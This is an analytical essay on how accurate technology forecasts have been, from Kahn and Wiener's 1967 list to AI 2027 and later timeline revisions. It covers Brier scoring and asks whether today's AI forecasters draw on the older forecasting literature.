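Kahn and Wiener's big projections are nearly impossible to mark right or wrong, but their book also lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts independently rated each innovation from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, and a 4 "just wrong". A 5 meant the forecast made the experts wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

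Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule is fairly strict. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2, meaning they thought it had come true, and the eighth gave it a 3, it would fail with an average of 2.125. Muehlhauser notes that averaging this kind of rating is technically improper, but he doubts that it changed the overall result. Vague wording was a bigger problem. The judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to people's homes but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

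Cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers were among the best-rated forecasts. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing's sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which already existed in 1967 and let forecasters see roughly what would become affordable. This is good evidence for trend extrapolation, though Albright proposed this explanation after seeing which field had done well.

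Whether 45% is a bad result depends on what Kahn and Wiener claimed. They wrote that for every item on the list, some responsible person could argue a "great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would happen, they were far too confident. By comparison, according to Muehlhauser, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answer to a hard general-knowledge question are typically right 70% to 80% of the time.

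On a milder reading, they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a great likelihood, which might mean anything from 65% to 90%, so they should have expected roughly 60 to 85 successes.

Muehlhauser leans towards the harsher reading because Kahn and Wiener go on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so he infers that they gave each of the first hundred more than 83%. The inference is reasonable but slightly too strong, since the most likely items on the second list could be more probable than the least likely items on the first. On either reading, 45 successes is too few.

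They may have made fewer mistakes than the count suggests, because forecasts for the same thirty-three years aren't independent. If they were, a hundred forecasts at 65% each should produce 65 successes, give or take about five, and 45 would be very unlikely. But if twenty of the innovations needed a common condition, such as generous public funding, one wrong assumption could have made all twenty forecasts fail.

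There is also no baseline, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts for the odds on the same hundred items. A score of 45% would be impressive if well-informed people at the time had expected 20 of the items to happen, but poor if they had expected 45 and could have said which ones.

### The better record of military forecasts

Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, is more optimistic about long-range forecasting. In the 1990s, many analysts published predictions about warfare in 2020. Kott and Perconti collected some of them and asked ten experienced military technologists to judge whether they had come true. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) reports that the predictions were 76% true on average and that such forecasts are generally 70% to 80% accurate. The figure was 89% when the judges instead assessed whether a prediction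 pointed in a promising direction and had seen significant progress.

Kott and Perconti's 76% is an average degree of truth, while Albright's 45% is the share of forecasts that passed a threshold. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that military forecasters were nearly twice as good as Kahn and Wiener. If judges found each of ten forecasts 76% true, the average would be 76%, but none would meet a threshold of 80%.

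The predictions also differed in difficulty. Kott mentions a prediction that some tank munitions would be laser-guided, which a single weapon could make true. Kahn and Wiener's predictions were often harder to fulfil because they required a technology to be inexpensive or in pervasive use. Albright also assessed every prediction on Kahn and Wiener's single list, while Kott and Perconti had to choose which predictions to include from many publications.

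Comparisons within each study are safer, because the same judges applied the same standard throughout. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were 87% accurate for information technologies, such as sensing and electronic warfare, and 65% accurate for physical technologies, such as vehicles, armour and guns. Albright found a gap in the same direction. These results should encourage people who forecast computing power, but neither study tested forecasts of what AI will be able to do with it.

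### Remembered predictions about AI

In a separate review of the original sources, Muehlhauser (2016) found that early AI researchers only partly deserve their reputation for absurd optimism. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in services that need face-to-face contact.

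In 1970 *Life* magazine published an even more famous prediction, quoting Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. He may not have said it, since the article also got basic details wrong, misspelling the name of the robot it was about and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

Some early predictions about AI really were optimistic. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate about sixteen years later, to 1994.

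A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer sample of opinion than the quotations. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said in twenty to fifty, and 42% said in more than fifty. Hardly anybody quotes this last group, though it was the largest. Muehlhauser regrets that the survey apparently didn't ask how confident the respondents were, because without that, later readers can't tell whether those who were wrong had also been overconfident.

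### Scoring a probability

A hit rate ignores confidence, so it treats a cautious guess and a rash promise alike. The simplest remedy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

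The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$. The score that forecaster should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the forecaster can control only the first term, which is smallest when $p = q$. With a true belief of 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while shading it up to 90% or down to 50% gives 0.25. If a tournament paid for accuracy by a cruder rule, such as counting how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%, it would give them no reason to distinguish 51% from 99%.

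We can use the score to calculate the penalty Kahn and Wiener would have received for their confidence. The last row below assumes that 20 of their 100 items were about computers and communication, and that 80% of those came true.

| Probability given to the innovations | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 92% for all of them | 0.47 |
| 75% for all of them | 0.34 |
| 50% for all of them | 0.25 |
| 45% for all of them | 0.25 |
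| 80% for computing, 36% for the rest | 0.22 |

At 92%, they would have done much worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% throughout, and even at 75% they would have done worse. Giving 45% to everything would have been perfectly calibrated, since 45% of the events happened, but it would not have helped anyone decide which innovation to prepare for. The last forecaster does best because they are calibrated and also distinguish the likelier items from the others.

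Kahn and Wiener could have done this. Elsewhere in *The Year 2000*, they say that when they give a range for a quantity, they would bet on it at two to one, or perhaps twenty to one. Brier's scoring rule had existed for seventeen years. Muehlhauser found no sign that they knew the research on calibration or had practised calibration.

### Forecasts on the record

Forecasting groups today more often write questions with clear answers. To check the earlier forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", a judge has to decide what counts as pervasive. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix real software problems. That prediction can be checked against the actual scores, without a panel of judges.

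Some of their definitions are still hard to observe. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to run that experiment, so people will have to infer whether that point has been reached.

Surveys now collect forecasts that can be checked within a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one run by the group AI Digest, with questions meant to track whether AI was on its way to automating AI research. Respondents overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when it reached 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. In July 2022, by contrast, Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated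 progress on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests for language models.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the coming year and later grades them itself. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Its success rate was 48%, or 57% if partial successes count as half. The 48% is close to Kahn and Wiener's 45%, but neither rate alone shows how good the forecasts were, because that also depends on how likely the predicted events seemed at the time.

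Public revisions are a further change from the 1960s. The AI Futures Project has published a history of its forecasters' medians for AGI:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

A history like this can be used to test forecasters before AGI arrives. Forecasters who expect to revise their estimate in a particular direction should do so now, so the direction of their revisions shouldn't be predictable. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests he was adjusting too slowly, though a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern. Since then it has moved in both directions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead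 (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount.

The drawback of frequent revision is that anybody who updates every quarter will hold an accurate forecast by the time the event happens. A forecasting record is useful only if each version counts for the period when people were relying on it.

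### *AI 2027* against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario several times. For anything measurable, it compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that value around October. It took about six months instead of two, so on this measure real progress was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

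AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. SWE-bench Verified scores were among the measures that lagged, rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule.

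The project then stretched the rest of the timeline by the same factor. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which would place these events between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

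The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged within each category first. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The project's reason for grouping the predictions is sensible, and it disclosed the alternatives, but it chose its method after seeing the data.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the headline figure relied on test scores and data centres, when the scenario depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The project itself estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted. A member of the project replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and that revenue is some evidence of what the models can do. Revenue does provide such evidence, but a company can earn a great deal from AI that writes ordinary software and contributes no ideas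 to AI research.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the pace from 65% to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the old predictions about test scores, which were behind schedule, and some about computing power, which were mostly on time, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up. Their biggest numerical error was about public attention, since the survey they had picked to measure it showed no increase. The scenario's "China Wakes Up" section had also failed. As far as they could tell, the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects, and American companies were less secure than in the scenario.

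Up to that point, most of the errors had made the scenario too fast. In November the project announced that it was now too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not be surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

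They acknowledged that this fitted their own model badly. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the team's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible. One such miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because someone who gives many events a 4% chance should see some of them happen. But this miss concerned the quantity their story depended on most, and they had made the forecast less than three months earlier. All of them now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

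METR's time horizons, by contrast, put AI progress behind the scenario's schedule. According to the February grading, AI models on that schedule would complete three-week coding tasks (about 120 working hours) 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's November results for public models imply 4.5 to 7 hours. Even at the current rate of doubling, that gap would take more than a year to close, though companies' stronger internal models probably narrow it. Someone could therefore call the scenario too slow or much too fast, depending on the measure they chose.

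In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts the November reading. Weeks earlier, he had published an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it. His own calculation had relied on informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, though he used a more modest factor of seven. METR gave these polls little weight. He then worked out that a factor of seven would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest models instead of going back to an older one. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a factor of about 1.3.

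He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress without AI doing the work. If he is right, events are probably still behind the scenario's schedule, and the project's revision was an overreaction to one report. The two sides disagree about something that has already happened, so even a carefully worded prediction can't be checked unless somebody measures the outcome.

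### From two years to twenty

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in August 2021, has been tested for longer than any other forecast by this group. It anticipated models that reason in steps, American export controls on chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't check the date could take it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the years since. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly review. People also know the 2021 scenario partly because it did well, and they are unlikely to look up scenarios that failed.

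A forecast that has been accurate for five years can still be wrong about the next five. *AI 2027* says that its forecast up to the end of 2026 rests largely on extending straight-line trends. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research in the scenario, and *AI 2027* calls the results inherently much less predictable. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold five times faster or slower than described. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would therefore mainly show that extending the trends worked for those years.

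Two forecasters might both expect AI to take over most AI research by 2028 but disagree about what happens next. One thinks it will master every other profession within a year. The other thinks it will stall for decades, because learning to run a hospital or a factory takes data that nobody can collect quickly. Until 2028, they would give the same answers to every question about coding tests, chips and revenue and receive the same Brier scores, so their records from those years couldn't help anyone choose between them.

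Tadepalli argues that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to superintelligence. The speedup at Anthropic therefore doesn't bear on their view, however large it is, but it does refute the claim that AI can't speed up research at all.

Long-range forecasts can be accurate. Kahn and Wiener thought uncertainties beyond five or ten years were usually too great for useful prediction, yet about 80% of their forecasts in computing and communication held up over thirty-three years. They happened to be right that the trends in that field would last, but checking their forecasts in 1969 couldn't have shown this. To get earlier evidence on today's disagreement, forecasters would have to pick questions on which the two sides already differ, such as how quickly AI will improve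 over the next year at tasks with little data and no automatic way to check the answers.

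## What AI forecasters cite from the older field

AI forecasters today can look up how Kahn and Wiener's predictions for 2000 turned out, since Albright and Muehlhauser both published reviews of them. AI forecasters also use trend lines, expert panels and scenarios like those of the older field, but it is less clear how well they know that field or whether they took their methods from it.

### Four explanations for a likeness

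The simplest explanation for a shared method is that the forecaster read about it in an older work and borrowed it. A citation where the forecaster describes the method is good evidence of this, as is a distinctive detail that two people would be unlikely to choose independently.

A forecaster can also learn a method from the older field indirectly, through a textbook, a colleague or a neighbouring field. Showing this requires evidence for each step. For a textbook, the evidence must show that the method in it came from the older work and that the forecaster learned the method from that textbook.

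Independent reinvention means working out the same method without having encountered it, even second-hand. It is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires evidence that no such encounter happened. Drafts and notes from the time would help, as would interviews.

Finally, two methods may only resemble each other. They can look alike but work differently, or share a technique too general to suggest that one forecasting group learned it from another. Fitting a straight line to logarithms is standard statistics, so two groups that do it may have no other connection. The best test is to compare the procedures step by step. For example, Delphi and the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel both question experts repeatedly, but only Delphi shows them the group's answers before each new round.

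A missing citation is compatible with all four explanations, because people don't cite everything they know. Suppose there is an even chance that a forecaster knows the older field, and that a forecaster who knows it would cite it in a technical paper 20% of the time. If the paper doesn't cite it, the chance that its writer knows the field is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

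which is hardly lower than before. If forecasters who knew the field would cite it 80% of the time, the chance would fall to 17%. So the inference depends on what people in a discipline normally cite. In machine learning, a long reference list may contain very little about method. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Epoch AI's founding paper on the subject, mostly cite papers about the AI models whose training compute they estimated.

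A citation doesn't prove direct borrowing either. Sevilla and colleagues cite Moore's 1965 article for the rule that transistor density doubles about every two years, but that article gave a doubling time of one year. Moore didn't give the two-year figure until 1975. Most people quote the later figure, so Sevilla and colleagues probably knew it from general use and added the original article as its source.

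### Nine names in seven works

The work of nine people covers much of the older field. Jantsch, Ayres and Martino wrote its surveys and handbooks, and Lenz set out early rules for extending trends. Helmer and Dalkey developed and tested Delphi, Sackman attacked it, and Harold Linstone co-edited a standard book about it in 1975. Ascher studied how accurate forecasts had been.

Seven influential works on AI make a reasonable sample to search for citations of the older field. Four are the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, Cotra's biological anchors report, METR's paper on time horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute's latest panel report. The other three are OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which drew attention to the growth of training compute; *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the AI Impacts survey; and *Timelines Forecast*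 (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which describes the *AI 2027* model.

| Work | What the check covered | Any of the nine names? | Closest references |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and compute* | text and notes; it has no reference list | none | Moore's law, an article by Hans Moravec |
| Cotra's report (2020) | unchecked | unknown | |
| Sevilla and colleagues | full reference list | none | Moore (1965), *AI and compute* |
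| Grace and colleagues | full reference list | none | Tetlock (2005), surveys of energy experts |
| Kwa and colleagues | all 52 references | none | *AI and compute*, Sevilla and colleagues, Cotra |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | main text, without links or footnotes | none | METR's time horizons |
| Forecasting Research Institute's latest report | unchecked | unknown | |

The older work is therefore absent from three full reference lists and appears to be absent from two online documents that have no reference list. The two unchecked works might cite it, since Cotra's report is much longer than a typical paper and had more room for history, and the Institute's researchers work on forecasting methods professionally.

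A search by surname also misses anyone who cites a different older work, and it can find the wrong person. For example, the only Lenz in the list by Sevilla and colleagues co-authored a 2021 paper on a language model.

The five works also aren't independent. Jurkovic co-wrote both METR's paper and the *AI 2027* timelines forecast. METR thanked Cotra for comments on a draft and Lifland for especially substantial ones. OpenAI thanked Katja Grace of AI Impacts for help with *AI and compute*, and Grace and colleagues thanked Sevilla, Cotra and Kokotajlo. People who read one another's drafts are likely to miss the same sources, so five missing citations from this group are weaker evidence about AI forecasters in general than five from people with no such ties.

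### Forecasters who do cite it

The clearest exception is *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for which Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used Delphi itself to decide what AI forecasters should study. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered four open questions about the field. The organisers then summarised the answers and sent them back for discussion. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

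Gruetzemacher and colleagues borrow directly from the older field. They credit Delphi to RAND, cite Helmer's 1967 paper on it, and say they drew on the book Linstone edited with Murray Turoff when they designed their questionnaire. They also cite *The Year 2000* and a textbook on technology forecasting, which they use to introduce trend extrapolation and scenario planning. They do not cite Ascher or the other six names.

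Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that the older field's leading journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, had published few broad studies of AI. They thought this might be because AI is harder to model than other technologies. The two fields had therefore neglected each other. The experts consulted by Gruetzemacher's team rated literature reviews as the most feasible of the methods they considered, and the team recommended that researchers make these reviews their highest priority.

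The older field has continued, and Tsai and colleagues list 14 surveys of its literature published between 1990 and 2021. Neither METR's paper nor the AI Impacts survey cites any of them.

François Lafond, who worked out with Doyne Farmer how fast the error in a trend line grows, connects the two fields more closely. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) gives a short history of technological forecasting, then reviews a decade of work at Oxford on performance curves, which show how a technology's cost or performance changes over time. Its bibliography includes Jantsch, Ayres and Martino, along with Albright's grading of Kahn and Wiener, and goes back to a 1937 article by S. C. Gilfillan on predicting inventions, published before the discipline was organised. It also includes the AI Impacts survey and recent papers on using language models as forecasters.

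Farmer now leads the Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change, and Lafond is its contact. According to INET Oxford, the research institute where they work, the programme covers the energy transition and AI, including how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. It will publish its data through the website Our World in Data. The programme is the best-documented link between the handbooks of the 1960s and current work on AI, because the same researchers cite the old books, develop the statistics and apply them. But it is too recent to explain how Epoch AI or METR came to draw trend lines years earlier.

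### Moore's law, Tetlock and RAND

Moore's law better explains those trend lines. In *AI and compute*, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with every two years under Moore's law. OpenAI also cited "the precedent for exponential trends in computing" as one reason to take seriously the possibility that the growth would continue.

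Epoch AI took over much of OpenAI's method. When a paper didn't report a model's training compute, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it using the two techniques in OpenAI's appendix. One is to count the operations in the model's design and multiply by the amount of training. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity that the developers probably used. Kwa and colleagues cite both papers as earlier work on forecasting, and Lifland and Jurkovic extend the METR trend. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, acknowledges that a straight line is a great starting point for a forecast and gives METR's trend as an example.

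Someone who learns trend extrapolation from Moore's law learns it from the method's most famous success. The trend lasted for decades, and companies planned around it. The many trends that bent or broke are much less well known, so a forecaster who learns from this example doesn't see a fair sample of the method's failures.

AI also had its own example of trend extrapolation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, published in 1995, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Many AI researchers have used the book, so AI forecasters may have learned the method from it, but none of the five checked works cites this forecast.

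None of the three full reference lists includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, another plausible link because he popularised long exponential curves of computing power. *AI and compute* doesn't mention him either. OpenAI refers readers to an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec for the early history of computing in AI. Kurzweil may have influenced some of these forecasters when they were younger, but their papers don't document it.

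METR's method has better-documented sources outside technology forecasting than within it. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with the idea of comparing AI systems by how long a task takes a human. They adapted their curve-fitting from the theory of educational testing, and they explain their one change, which was to use human time as the measure of difficulty instead of inferring difficulty from test results. Most of the method came from these sources rather than from 1960s forecasting.

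Tetlock's influence is equally clear and extends beyond the Forecasting Research Institute. Grace and colleagues cite his 2005 book for the warning that experts in a subject often forecast it badly. The book is about political judgment, though, and neither Grace nor Gruetzemacher traces his tournaments back to Delphi. His work and RAND's share features such as collecting separate forecasts and letting people revise them, but this evidence doesn't show why.

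The link to RAND is certain only where forecasters use Delphi by name, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did. A shared funder is weaker evidence of a connection. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the AI Impacts survey and Sevilla's work on the compute paper, and it also published some of Muehlhauser's reviews of old forecasts. AI forecasters could therefore easily have read those reviews, though that doesn't show that they used them.

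### Lost credit and lost warnings

A missing citation matters more when the older work contains a warning that the new one lacks. If it only leaves Lenz or Jantsch without credit, it matters mainly to historians. *AI and compute* is a useful test because its trend line soon stopped matching events.

OpenAI did include a warning. It wrote that past trends weren't enough to predict how long the growth would last, but it gave no range for how wrong an extrapolation might be. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had the largest training run of 2017, and GPT-3 had the largest of 2020. The papers describing them appeared 31 months apart, so doubling every 3.4 months would have meant

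$$2^{31/3.4} \approx 550$$

times as much compute. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much. The extended line was too high by a factor of about 370. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. But even over the whole decade from 2012 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months, which is growth of about 4.3-fold a year instead of more than tenfold.

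Farmer and Lafond had published their error formula before OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI had about five years of data, for which the formula gives a typical error of $2.8K$ over 31 months. If training compute were as erratic as the cost of DNA sequencing, the most volatile case mentioned earlier, the forecast would typically be off by a factor of ten. Including that range would have made OpenAI's warning far more informative than a general caution, but the range would still have been much too narrow.

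Using OpenAI's techniques also helped Sevilla and colleagues find out why their estimate of the same trend differed from OpenAI's. For almost the same period, from September 2012 to December 2017, their larger dataset gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, so the difference didn't come from a mistake in measuring those years. They found that either adding later years or treating the very largest models as a separate trend was enough to explain it.

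Sevilla and colleagues also had to decide, as older forecasters had, whether to plot only record-setting cases. Lenz's generation generally favoured records because they show what is possible. Sevilla and colleagues checked the records separately but advised against relying on them, because a few extravagant projects can dominate the result. Including two versions of AlphaGo, for example, noticeably slowed their recent trend. Discussing the older practice would have helped readers see that there are arguments on both sides.

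The AI Impacts survey leaves out Sackman's complaint about the undeserved authority of experts, but only the credit to him is missing. Grace and colleagues make much the same point about their own respondents, who as far as they know have no special skill at forecasting. They also have stronger evidence than Sackman did that wording matters. In a related study they cite, college graduates gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The omission of Dalkey's experiments matters more, because he tested feedback, which the survey didn't use.

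The warnings about *AI 2027* came from readers. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added the words "within this range" to their claim that the ceiling on RE-Bench scores hardly mattered. They also disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and shifted the median by about nine months. Ascher's 1978 book might have prompted them to test their assumptions more widely, but it would not have helped them find the programming error.

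Ascher's absence matters most in the work that cites the older field best. In their research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that "little work exists" on how effective long-range forecasting is, and they proposed comparing methods such as Delphi, prediction markets and tournaments. That was fair, but they left out Ascher's conclusion that core assumptions are the largest source of error. If he was right, an experiment that compares methods while everyone uses the same assumptions will miss that source. Researchers following the agenda could have added a second comparison, with one method and several sets of assumptions. A footnote in the agenda recommends Kott and Perconti's paper, which cites Ascher.
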